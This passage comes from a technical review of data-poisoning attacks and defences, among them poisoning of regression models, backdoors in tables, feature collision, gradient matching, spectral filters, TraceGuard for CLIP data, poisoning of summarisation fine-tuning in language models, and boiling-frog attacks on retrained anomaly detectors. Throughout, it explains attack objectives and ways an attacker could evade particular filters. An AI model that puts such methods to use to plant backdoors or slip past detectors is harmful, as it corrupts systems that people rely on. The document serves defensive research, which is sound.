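The two objectives can differ greatly in scale. Without an adjustment, the detection term dominated as soon as α fell below 1, and the poison changed abruptly from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking points. The researchers therefore divide each objective by a reference value so that changing α alters the poison gradually. They then improve the poison points in small steps, as in the bilevel attacks on classifiers.

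The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. The experiments used data on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use, with training sets of 253 to 9,868 points. Poisoned points replaced genuine ones in steps of about 7.5%, up to 45% of the training data.

The defences included TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which filters by gradient. Two others appeared in a later comparison:

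- **Proda**, from *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), fits models to many random groups of points, here five at a time. It refits each model to the training points with the lowest errors and keeps the model with the lowest error overall. If 40% of the data is poisoned, a group of five is entirely clean about 8% of the time, so about 140 groups make it almost certain that at least one is.
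- **DUTI** uses a small trusted set to find the training points that most affect the model's error on it.

### When filtering is worse than no defence

With α = 0.1, most defences left the model less accurate than it would have been without them. Even with α = 1, where the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data. TRIM, SEVER and Proda generally did well against small amounts of poison but badly against large amounts. Huber regression performed poorly on every dataset except the one on energy use.

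A simplified case shows how a filter can add to the damage. Suppose a model predicts one number for everyone, and the genuine values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker supplies 30% of the data, all exactly 1 above the true mean. Without a filter, the prediction is 0.30 too high.

Now suppose the defender runs TRIM and discards 40% of the data. The first fit is also about 0.30 too high, so the poison is only 0.70 away from it, closer than half of the genuine values are. TRIM discards the more distant genuine values, most of them low, and the next fit moves towards the poison. This repeats until the prediction is 0.84 too high. Every discarded point is genuine, and the mean squared error on clean data is 71% above its minimum, compared with 9% without a filter. If the defender knew that exactly 30% was poison and discarded only that much, the prediction would still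 be 0.72 too high.

Some of the harm in the experiments may come from how the researchers set up the defences. Defences that had to be told how many points to reject discarded 40% at every poisoning level. When 7.5% of the data is poisoned, even a defence that ranked the points perfectly would then remove more than a third of the genuine ones, and at 45% it would leave some poison behind. A defender who knew the true amount of poison would do better, but few defenders know it, and the simplified case shows that knowing it isn't always enough.

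Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also attacked small neural networks trained on the loan and heart data. The networks were more vulnerable than the linear models, and most defences again failed when the attacker tried to avoid detection.

### BayesClean

The same researchers propose a defence called BayesClean, which doesn't require the defender to guess how much poison there is. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a variance as well as a prediction for each point x:

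variance = 1/β + xᵀΣx

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second reflects uncertainty about the line. Poison that doesn't follow the clean pattern raises the estimated noise, so BayesClean accepts a wider range of values.

BayesClean accepts points within half a standard deviation of the prediction, flags those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers also rejected the flagged points. (Their printed formula compares the size of the label with the size of the prediction plus a margin, which isn't quite the same rule. The calculations here follow the paper's description of an interval around the prediction.)

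BayesClean was competitive with other defences when there was little poison and did better than most once poison exceeded about 20–30% of the data, including when the attacker tried to be stealthy. DUTI also did well, helped by its trusted data, except on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records.

If clean errors follow a bell curve, BayesClean's fixed limits would discard about 62% of an unpoisoned dataset, because only 38% of the errors fall within half a standard deviation. This may be acceptable with thousands of similar records, but it could remove most of the information about unusual cases. The experiments also helped every defence by scaling the data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean points, which a real defender wouldn't know.

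Carnerero-Cano and colleagues don't report an attack designed against BayesClean. Their stealthiest poison tends to lie one standard deviation from the clean line, outside BayesClean's limit of half a standard deviation, but an attacker who knew the limit could move the poison closer. The table shows what would happen in the simplified case, again with 30% poison. Each figure is the prediction error, in standard deviations of the clean data.

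| Position of the poison | No filter | TRIM | BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 above the true mean | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 above the true mean | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In the first row, BayesClean removes all the poison but barely improves the prediction, because the poison has already moved the centre of the accepted range and the filter keeps too many high genuine values and too few low ones. In the second row, the attacker chooses less extreme values and does more damage. BayesClean accepts all the poison and discards about two-thirds of the genuine points, which more than doubles the error. Real datasets have many features and may behave differently, but BayesClean's good results so far do not show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

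### Backdoors in tables

Many tables used for classification mix numbers with categories such as occupation or marital status. Backdoor triggers are awkward to design for these tables because an attacker can't add a small amount to an occupation. To solve this, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, temporarily replace each category with a number based on how often it occurs. The most common category becomes 0, and rarer ones get values closer to 1.

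The attacker can then search for one set of changes to add to any row, limited so that every feature stays within its normal range. The search minimises

−log(probability of the attacker's chosen class) + 0.1 × ‖x̂ − m‖₁ + 0.1 × ‖x̂ − m‖²

where x̂ is the altered row and m contains the most common value of each feature. The first term makes the trigger effective, and the other two pull the altered rows towards common values. The attacker applies the changes to some training rows, gives them the chosen label, and converts the numbers back to categories.

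On the Adult census data, the indiscriminate attacks tested by Suya and colleagues barely affected a linear classifier. A backdoor was much more successful. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class 93–99.6% of the time across four types of model, while accuracy on clean data changed by less than one percentage point.

Tajalli and colleagues then tried two common outlier detectors on the poisoned data. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each row is alone, and treats rows that need few splits as unusual. DBSCAN groups rows that have enough close neighbours and marks the rest as outliers. The results with 2% poison were:

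| Dataset | Detector | Poisoned rows caught | Clean rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Isolation forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census records | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest cover | Isolation forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest cover | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

The isolation forest did worse than chance. Flagging the same number of rows at random would have caught about 10 poisoned rows in the census data and 186 in the forest data. DBSCAN also did worse than chance on the census data, flagging 56% of the clean rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. On the forest data it did slightly better than chance, flagging 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the clean ones.

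The attack's search has a general preference for common values but doesn't use an isolation-forest score or DBSCAN rule. That preference was enough for the isolation forest to score the poisoned rows as more ordinary than genuine ones. A defender could respond by looking for rows that are too ordinary, much like the proximity filter for Beta Poisoning. An attacker who expected this could weaken the preference for common values.

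Spectral Signatures, a more specialised defence that looks for poison in a trained network's internal representation, also failed in more than three-quarters of cases, even though the researchers gave it the poisoning rate. They then submitted poisoned tables to Google's AutoML service, which trained models on them without issuing a warning. The trigger worked in these models at least 97% of the time on all five datasets.

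### Language models as filters for wearable sensors

Wearable devices use accelerometers and gyroscopes to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. An attacker who changes the activity labels in the training data can make the recogniser unreliable. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose using large language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, to find and repair the poisoned data.

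The language model is prompted to act as an expert, examine the sensor readings step by step, decide whether someone has tampered with them, and suggest a clean alternative. The prompt may include zero, one or several worked examples. The group's earlier system used no examples and aimed to identify and correct tampered activity labels. It detected them better than it corrected them, and a wrong correction adds a new error to the data.

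Without examples in the prompt, the language model acts as a fixed filter, since the poisoned dataset can't change its rule. This is an advantage over TRIM and BayesClean, which start from a model fitted to the poisoned data. If the prompt includes examples, they have to be trusted data.

Flipped labels are a fairly easy test for this kind of filter. If a record shows the rhythmic movement of someone jogging but is labelled "sitting", the language model can detect the contradiction with only general knowledge of what jogging looks like. Success on such records wouldn't show that it could detect slightly altered readings, or false labels applied only to ambiguous records, such as a slow walk that could pass for climbing stairs. The attacker could also run candidate records through the same commercial language model and submit only those it accepted.

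## Experiments on deep networks

Most of the earlier filters measured how far a record's numbers lay from those of other records, while the language-model filter for wearable sensors judged a record by its meaning. Filters for deep networks usually fall between these two approaches. A deep network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its features, before choosing an answer, and these filters measure distances between features instead of between inputs.

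### From pixels to features

Raw pixels are a poor basis for a filter. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 255. If each value varies within a class with a standard deviation of 60, a typical photograph lies about 3,330 from the class average. An attacker who shifts every value by 16, in a pattern unrelated to the picture, raises that distance by about 3%, to 3,440. Ordinary photographs vary in their distance from the average by far more than that.

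Distances between features are more informative because a trained network places pictures of similar things close together. If a picture looks like a dog to a person but the network places it among the fish, a feature-space filter can detect the mismatch.

How well the filter works then depends on the network. If the defender trains that network on the data to be cleaned, the poison can influence both the centroids and how the filter measures distance. Training can hide poison, because a large network learns to group examples by their labels even when the labels are wrong, but it can also expose poison, because a network that has learned to respond to a trigger may give all the triggered images similar features.

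A network trained on other data avoids this problem, but it may not capture the small details that the attack depends on. If the network is public, the attacker can also test poison against it.

### Feature collision and the nearest-neighbour filter

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in *Poison Frogs* (2018), as a targeted clean-label attack. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an altered image x that minimises

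‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features that the network computes for x. The first term pulls the altered image towards the fish in feature space, while the second keeps it looking like the original dog. The number β sets the balance. A human expert would label x "dog", and the label would be correct. When the defender trains the network's final layer to call x a dog, the boundary moves, and the fish may end up on the dog side.

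Peri and colleagues responded with a filter called Deep k-NN. According to *SAGE*, it removes an example if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. The altered dog image lies among fish images, so the filter removes it. An attacker could in principle place enough poisoned images around the target to make their label the most common, but the tests in *SAGE* set k to the number of examples in a class, 5,000 on CIFAR-10. The 500 poisoned images were too few to form a majority.

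Those tests repeated each attack on 20 combinations of target and class. With pixel changes of up to 16, feature collision succeeded in 25% of trials without a filter and in 10% with Deep k-NN. The success rate of bullseye polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target with poisoned points, fell from 100% to 0%.

### Gradient matching

Feature collision works best when the defender reuses a pretrained network and trains only the last layer. If the defender trains the whole network from scratch, the features change throughout training, and images that collide in the attacker's network may not collide in the defender's.

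*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) solved this by targeting the training updates directly. The simplest way to make a network call the fish a dog would be to add the fish to the training data with the label "dog", so that each training step pushes the parameters towards that answer. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel the fish, but can alter genuine dog pictures so that together they push the parameters in nearly the same direction.

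Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and g_p the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The attack takes a network already trained on clean data, selects images from the class the attacker wants, and changes them over 250 small steps, never altering a pixel value by more than a fixed limit. At each step it also shifts, crops or flips the images at random, so that the poison survives the same treatment during the defender's training. The attacker repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the best result.

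If the gradient of the whole training loss has a positive inner product with g_t, a small enough training step also reduces the loss on the mislabelled target. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps stay small, training approaches a point where small changes to the network's weights no longer reduce the target's loss. The gradients may not stay aligned, because the attacker computes the alignment for a single network, but the inner product stayed positive throughout a training run in which it was measured.

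The researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained an 18-layer network from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective in the same set-up. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the attack worked 80% of the time. It altered 0.05% of the images and changed their pixel values by at most 8 each. Accuracy on other inputs barely changed, falling by about 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

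The attack was less reliable when the attacker guessed the wrong kind of network. On a shared benchmark with smaller pixel changes, poison made with an 18-layer ResNet succeeded in 45% of trials against the same design and 8% against VGG11. Building the poison with several designs at once raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. The attack put its chosen label first in one run out of five against Google's AutoML service.

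### A filter that barely beat chance

Geiping and colleagues also tested whether an outlier filter could remove their poison from CIFAR-10. They raised the poison to 4% of the training set and let the filter discard the most unusual images. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 248 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 467 | 400 |

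The filter picked up a real difference, but one far too small to be useful. If it had chosen 500 images at random, the number of poisoned ones would typically vary by about 10 between runs, so an excess of 48 is unlikely to be luck.

The random-removal figures imply that 40% of the filtered images were poisoned, although the stated rate is 4%. The 4% is a share of all 50,000 training images, which makes 2,000 poisoned images. The attack takes all of these from the class it wants the target to join. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 40% of that class was poisoned.

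This test is unusually hard for the filter because, when two-fifths of a class is poisoned, the poison strongly influences what counts as typical, and a rule that looks for rare points finds little. The filter might have done better in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, which poisoned 1% of the data, or 10% of one class. The result is good evidence against this kind of outlier rule under heavy poisoning of a single class, but weaker evidence about small attacks or other filters.

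Still, the filter removed 500 images and left 1,752 of the 2,000 poisoned ones in place. Attacks designed with only 500 poisoned images worked about 90% of the time, so removing an eighth of the poison would probably make little difference. Removing data at random didn't help much either. When the researchers discarded half of a poisoned ImageNet training set, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they discarded 70%, it succeeded in three.

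### Spectral signatures

Backdoors seem easier to find in feature space because many training images contain the same trigger. Spectral Signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) relies on this. Like SEVER, its filter scores examples along the direction in which they vary most, but it uses a network's features instead of gradients and treats each class separately. The defender trains a network on the unfiltered data, removes the highest-scoring examples, and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples.

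The poison affects the first network, but here the defender hopes to benefit from that. If the network has learned to predict the class from the trigger, the triggered images may have features that differ from those of genuine members of the class.

A simplified case shows how much separation the filter needs. Suppose a class has 5,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and the trigger moves an image's features by a along one direction. In that direction, the clean and the poisoned images each have a variance of 1. The variance of the whole class is then

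1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × a²

Suppose also that some harmless property, such as the background, produces a variance of 4 in another direction. If a = 10, the variance along the trigger's direction is 10, which is the largest, so the filter uses that direction. It removes 750 images, including all 500 poisoned ones.

If an attacker reduces a to 5, the variance falls to 3.25. The filter then picks out background variation rather than the poison, and it catches only about 75 of the 500 poisoned images, the same number as random removal would. A cut halfway between the two groups would still put over 99% of the images on the correct side, if the defender knew which direction to examine.

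A later filter, SPECTRE, handles this case by estimating how clean features vary and rescaling the features so that ordinary variation is the same in every direction. The background's variance is then 1, and the trigger's 3.25 is again the largest. The attacker can respond by reducing the value of a again. At a = 1, the trigger's variance is only 1.09, which is less than the variance of about 1.7 that chance alone would produce in some direction with 512 features.

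### Attacks that reduce the separation

Reducing the separation wouldn't necessarily weaken the backdoor. The attack requires the network to place triggered images on the chosen class's side of its boundary, but they can be mixed in with the genuine images there. The separation that Spectral Signatures relies on is a side effect of how networks often learn triggers, and an attacker can try to prevent it.

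Tan and Shokri (2020) changed the training itself to get past outlier filters. Their attacker adds a second objective that penalises the network when the features of clean and poisoned examples differ. This requires control over training, so it threatens people who download a finished model, but an attacker who can only contribute data cannot use it.

Qi and colleagues (2023) achieved a similar effect by changing only the training data. Their attacker also puts the trigger on some images and leaves their correct labels in place, so the network can't treat the trigger as decisive by itself. The trigger in the training images is weaker than the one the attacker uses later. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cite both works as evidence that poisoned features can resemble clean ones while the attack still works, and describe filtering as an arms race between attackers and detectors.

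*SAGE* reports recent tests in which these filters performed unevenly. In each attack, the attacker poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class (1% of the whole dataset) without changing any labels. Narcissus searches for an effective trigger. The three versions of Wicked Oddities use a fixed trigger and choose which images to put it on, because some images contribute more to the attack than others. The table gives the percentage of triggered test images that received the attacker's label.

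| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Wicked Oddities, blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 |

A defender who had tested either filter only on Narcissus would think it effective. Yet SPECTRE made almost no difference to the patch version of Wicked Oddities, and activation clustering did nothing useful against any of the three. These attackers chose images for their effect on the network, so the filters failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

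### The argument that effective poison leaves a trace

An attacker can create poisoned examples with ordinary pixels, ordinary features and correct labels. But these examples still have to change the model, and several defences look for signs of that influence instead of checking whether the examples look unusual.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) begin by observing that most poisoned images may not matter. They took 500 images poisoned by gradient matching and tried different combinations to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. For a network trained from scratch, that subset was 8% of the images, or about 40. When the defender trained only the last layer, it was around 90%.

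They attribute the difference to the limit on pixel changes. When a network is trained from scratch, the gradient has a huge number of components, and the attacker can bring the gradients of only a few images close enough to the target's without visibly altering those images. When training changes only the last layer, the attacker has far fewer components to match.

The images that do get close should become isolated. Each starts from a different photograph, and during training its gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. Yang and colleagues argue that, along the way, this gradient resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other effective images. In support, they found on CIFAR-10 that the gradients of effective poison became very different from each other after a few rounds of training, before the attack took hold.

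Their defence, EPIC, uses that isolation. During training, it repeatedly chooses central examples in each class, called medoids, according to their gradients. It assigns every other example to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid with nothing assigned to it. Yang and colleagues found that filters based on high loss or low confidence mostly dropped clean images, since effective poison may fit its label well.

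The argument depends on the poisoned images following separate paths. An attacker might start from near-identical photographs, or surround each effective image with others that have similar gradients, so that none is isolated. Either change would use up some of the attacker's budget and might weaken the attack, which would help the defender even if the filter missed the poison.

### Counting poison and stopping attacks

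*SAGE* tested EPIC and Deep k-NN against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of up to 16:

| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images removed | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95 | 94.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10 | 90.1 |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5 | 87.9 |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5 | 89.9 |

EPIC was worse than chance at detecting poisoned images. It dropped 40% of the training set, including 60 poisoned images. Random removal of the same number of images would have caught about 200. Yet the attack succeeded in only one of 20 trials. This makes sense if the 60 included most of the 40 or so images that mattered to the attack, but the tests didn't check which poisoned images EPIC dropped.

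Differences in training might also explain some of the fall in attack success. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, yet accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points. Removing so few images shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the networks with a defence were probably trained somewhat differently from those without one. A control that used the same training and removed the same number of images at random would settle the question, but *SAGE* doesn't include one.

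### Agreement between rankings

Li and colleagues do include such controls. Their filter, TraceGuard, cleans training data that pairs images with captions or other text. It computes features with public versions of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text. The defender doesn't retrain these networks, so the poison can't influence them.

The filter looks for patterns that an attack may need to repeat. If an attacker attaches the same phrase to many unrelated pictures, for example, the pictures most similar to a poisoned one will usually have different captions. One of the six measurements captures this directly. For example i, it takes the k most similar images and averages how closely their captions match the caption of i:

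S(i) = (1/k) × Σ over similar images j of (caption of i · caption of j)

Here each caption stands for its vector of CLIP features, scaled to length 1, and the dot product is the similarity between two vectors. A low value is suspicious. Other measurements swap the roles of image and text, count how often a phrase occurs across the collection, or test whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its surroundings better.

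TraceGuard combines the six measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top tenth. It then looks for a group of examples that rank highly much more often than the rest, and may adjust that group by searching for an uncommon phrase its members share. The defender doesn't have to supply the poisoning rate.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The next-best filter at removing poison caught 46.9% of it and discarded 23% of the clean examples. The choice of examples mattered. On the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard reduced the success rate to about 4%, while removing the same number of examples at random or by ordinary image–text similarity left it above 87%.

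A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. The filter found 91.3% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing only the detected poison, and no clean data, left about 9% of the poison in place, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing all the poison lowered the success rate to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues then weakened five attacks without changing the share of poisoned examples. As the attacks became less effective, the poisoned examples looked more like clean ones on the six measurements. This supports a link between an attack's strength and its visibility, though the researchers call the link an empirical prediction, not a guarantee.

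Attacks designed to evade TraceGuard gave mixed results:

- **BadCLIP++.** When the attacker changed both images and wording, the filter found only 1% of the poison. But the changes had already cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%, so there was little left to defend against.
- **Text-Guided Backdoor.** Using just two alternative phrasings reduced the share of poison found from 100% to about 13%. The attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

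The first result is good for the defender, because the attacker avoided detection only by giving up most of the damage. In the second, the attacker gave up less. The success rate of 16.5% is well below the 31% the original attack reached in a run without a filter, but it is ten times what the filter allowed before the attacker adapted.

TraceGuard also has trouble with small amounts of poison. It missed BadCLIP++ at every rate tested between zero and 5%, and the attack by Geiping and colleagues poisoned only 0.05% of ImageNet. TraceGuard also removed clean data, discarding 5–10% of the examples in poison-free collections from a single source and 20% of those in a mixed one.

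### Starting from known poison

*SAGE* instead assumes that the defender has already identified a few poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, provides the features.

The filter estimates the probability that an unverified image i is poisoned from its similarity to the verified ones:

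ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j, gⱼ is 1 for verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender removes the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13, close to one of the values reported in the paper. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones, its score is 0.83 and the filter removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples falls to 0.75, the score is 0.41 and the filter keeps the image. Because there are ten times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the filter removes an image only if its similarity to the poisoned examples exceeds its similarity to the clean ones by about 0.18.

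On CIFAR-10, the filter found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every test of feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. At most 5% of these attacks succeeded after filtering. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the filter found about half the poison, and the success rate of bullseye polytope fell from 30% to 10%. Backdoors were harder to stop, with Narcissus still working on 13% of triggered images and the three Wicked Oddities attacks on 27–46%.

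The hard part is finding the first two poisoned examples. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a perfect inspector choosing images at random would need to check about 200 on average to find two. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that kept their correct labels. At that rate, finding two would take more than 1,400 checks. The method therefore suits a defender who has already found poison through an investigation or a previous incident better than one who only suspects it.

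The same study found that several defences built on trusted clean data failed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them worse than guessing. The defence in *SAGE* needs far fewer verified images, so they are easier to check carefully, but the paper doesn't measure what happens when one of them is poisoned.

The paper also leaves adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker won't normally know which images the defender has verified. But the filter assumes that unverified poison resembles verified poison, so an attacker could try to evade it by making the poisoned images different from each other. This would probably weaken each image's effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

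### Filtering text for fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, so each example carries more weight than it would in the original training. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies poisoning at this stage in models that summarise documents. The attackers leave the documents unchanged but alter the reference summaries by reversing the sentiment, inserting toxic language, changing a fact such as a name or number, or skewing how the summary portrays a demographic group. The attacks use no trigger, and the summaries still score well on the usual quality measure, which counts words shared with a reference.

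The first stage of the filter looks for examples with an unusually strong effect on the model. It fine-tunes the model on all the data and estimates how giving each example more weight would change the loss on about 1,000 clean documents. For example i, the estimate is

−g_vᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where g_v is the gradient on the clean documents, gᵢ is the gradient on the example, and H measures curvature, as in the influence attack on linear classifiers. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers use an approximation.

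The filter flags the 20% of examples with the strongest estimated influence as suspects. A second stage checks each suspect for the four kinds of tampering, for example by comparing the summary's sentiment with the document's. This stage can detect only the kinds of harm the defender has thought of.

Across nine models and six datasets with 10% of the data poisoned, 71–86% of the poison fell within the top 20%, depending on the model and the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh then tested an attacker who spread the poison evenly over high, medium and low levels of influence. Recall, the share of poison found, dropped from 90.4% to 73.8%, and precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, from 89.2% to 84.6%.

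The true loss of recall may be larger. The second stage examines only the suspects, so the filter can't find more poison than the first stage passes on. Yet for every model and attack, the reported recall is higher than the share of the poison that fell in the top 20%. On the BART model with reversed sentiment, for instance, the first stage captured 86% of the poison, but recall was 93%. These figures are consistent if recall counts only the poison among the suspects, in which case the filter found about 80% of the total. If recall was measured the same way in the adaptive test, and only a third of the poison was influential enough to reach the second stage, then the filter found 73.8% of that third, or about a quarter of all the poison.

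The adaptive attack also undermines the researchers' suggestion that a defender without clean validation documents can select low-influence examples from the untrusted data and treat them as clean. An attacker who puts a third of the poison in the low-influence range would contaminate the documents that the filter uses to measure influence.

After detection, the defender partly reverses the training on the flagged examples by adjusting the model to fit them less well. According to the paper's table of adaptive tests, this removed the bad behaviour in 89.2% of cases under the mixed-influence attack and 90.5% under the standard one. The paper's introduction gives 78–82% and 85.3% for the same comparison, so it is uncertain how much the mixed-influence attack weakens the defence.

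Thota and Nilizadeh also propose a test that doesn't use the training data. It makes small changes to a document's opening sentences and measures how much more often the model leaves them out of its summary. Clean models scored 3.0 on average, and models poisoned with the mixed-influence attack scored 8.1, above the cut-off of 7.5. The spread-out poison was harder to find in the data, but it still changed how the trained model behaved.

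## Studies of detectors that are retrained on incoming data

Most of the filters described so far clean a fixed dataset once. Detectors of spam, malware and network intrusions can't rely on one cleaned dataset for long, because normal activity changes. Web traffic varies with the time of day, for example, and new software alters the requests a server receives. Operators therefore let a detector keep learning from the data it monitors. The detector compares each new item with a baseline and, if the item passes, uses it to update the baseline.

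A patient attacker can exploit this retraining. Suppose a detector accepts anything within 10 units of its baseline, and the attacker wants to send something 15 units away. The attacker can first send many items 10 units away in the same direction. Each one passes and pulls the baseline slightly closer to the target, until the detector accepts the real attack. Researchers often call this a boiling-frog attack.

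Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that developers also collect malware examples from honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks. An attacker may therefore be able to contribute training data by attacking a honeypot, without submitting anything to a dataset.

### How far the baseline can move

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move the centre of a simple detector. The detector accepts any point within a radius R of its centre. Each accepted point moves the centre 1/n of the way towards it, where n is the number of past points that the centre reflects. The attacker knows where the centre is, because anyone who observes the same traffic can estimate it.

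The attacker's best choice is always a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. It moves the centre by R/n. The clean points average out at the original centre, so once the centre has moved a distance d, a clean point pulls it back by d/n on average. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the updates, the expected movement per update is

νR/n − (1 − ν)d/n

The centre settles where this is zero:

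d = νR / (1 − ν)

Since ν/(1 − ν) is the number of poisoned points per clean point, this is the poisoning rate ε times R. On average, the centre moves no further than εR, however long the attack lasts.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every clean point, even after the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial and later drop it. In practice, clean points on the far side begin to fall outside the radius, so the detector ignores them just when they would pull the centre back most strongly.

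A single measurement whose clean values are spread evenly between −R and R shows how much this matters. Once the centre has moved by d, the detector rejects a share d/2R of the clean values, and the average of the rest is d/2 instead of 0. The pull back towards the original centre is then

(1 − ν) × (1 − d/2R) × (d/2) / n

This is at most (1 − ν)R/4n. An attacker who supplies more than 20% of the updates can overcome it and move the centre indefinitely.

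| Attacker's share of updates | Final shift if all clean points pass | Final shift if the detector rejects distant clean points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03R | 0.06R |
| 30% | 0.43R | No limit |
| 50% | 1.00R | No limit |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

An attacker who supplies every update moves the centre by R with every n points. Kloft and Laskov compare this with a detector that keeps all old data, whose centre becomes harder to move as data accumulate. If both detectors start with 1,000 points, moving the centre by 5R takes 5,000 poisoned points with the fixed memory and at least 147,000 with the unlimited one. But the detector with unlimited memory also adapts very slowly to genuine changes.

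They also tested a detector that replaces the stored point most similar to each new arrival, which should preserve the variety of the data. The attacker still moved the centre steadily, and with many features moved it even faster than under the simpler rule.

### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov then used 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types from a penetration-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The attacks typically lay only 0.06R to 0.18R outside the accepted region.

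According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide these attacks, depending on the type. The researchers tested this prediction by simulating the hardest case, an attack on a Microsoft web server. The attacker failed to hide it with 14% of the traffic but succeeded with 16%.

Kloft and Laskov think that generating so much traffic would take a great deal of resources on a busy site. It would take far less on a quiet one, since a detector for a rarely used service might see only a few hundred requests a day. The poison need not disrupt anything, because an attacker can put almost any content in the body of a request that normally has no body, and the server should ignore it.

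To prevent the runaway shift in the table, Kloft and Laskov suggest watching the detector's false-alarm rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier, safe version. The average shift is then at most

R × [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 3% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.036R, only slightly above the original limit.

However, the operator has to know which alarms are false. The experiment measured the false-alarm rate on 500 requests known to be harmless. For a working system, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, and only then letting the detector learn from it. This check becomes less reliable if the attacker can contaminate the data used for the estimate. An attacker could also deliberately push the rate over the limit, which would stop the detector from adapting to genuine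 changes.

### A network monitor poisoned over several weeks

The same approach works on detectors that don't use a centre. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a monitor for denial-of-service attacks in a backbone network. The monitor works like the SVD filter. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions in which traffic normally varies, and flags measurements that those directions don't explain.

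The attacker controls one of the network's access points and plans to flood a particular route. During the week before the flood, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along that route. The chaff makes the route's traffic vary so much that PCA includes the variation in its model of normal traffic, and the flood then deviates little from that model. A spectral filter would instead treat high variance in one direction as a warning.

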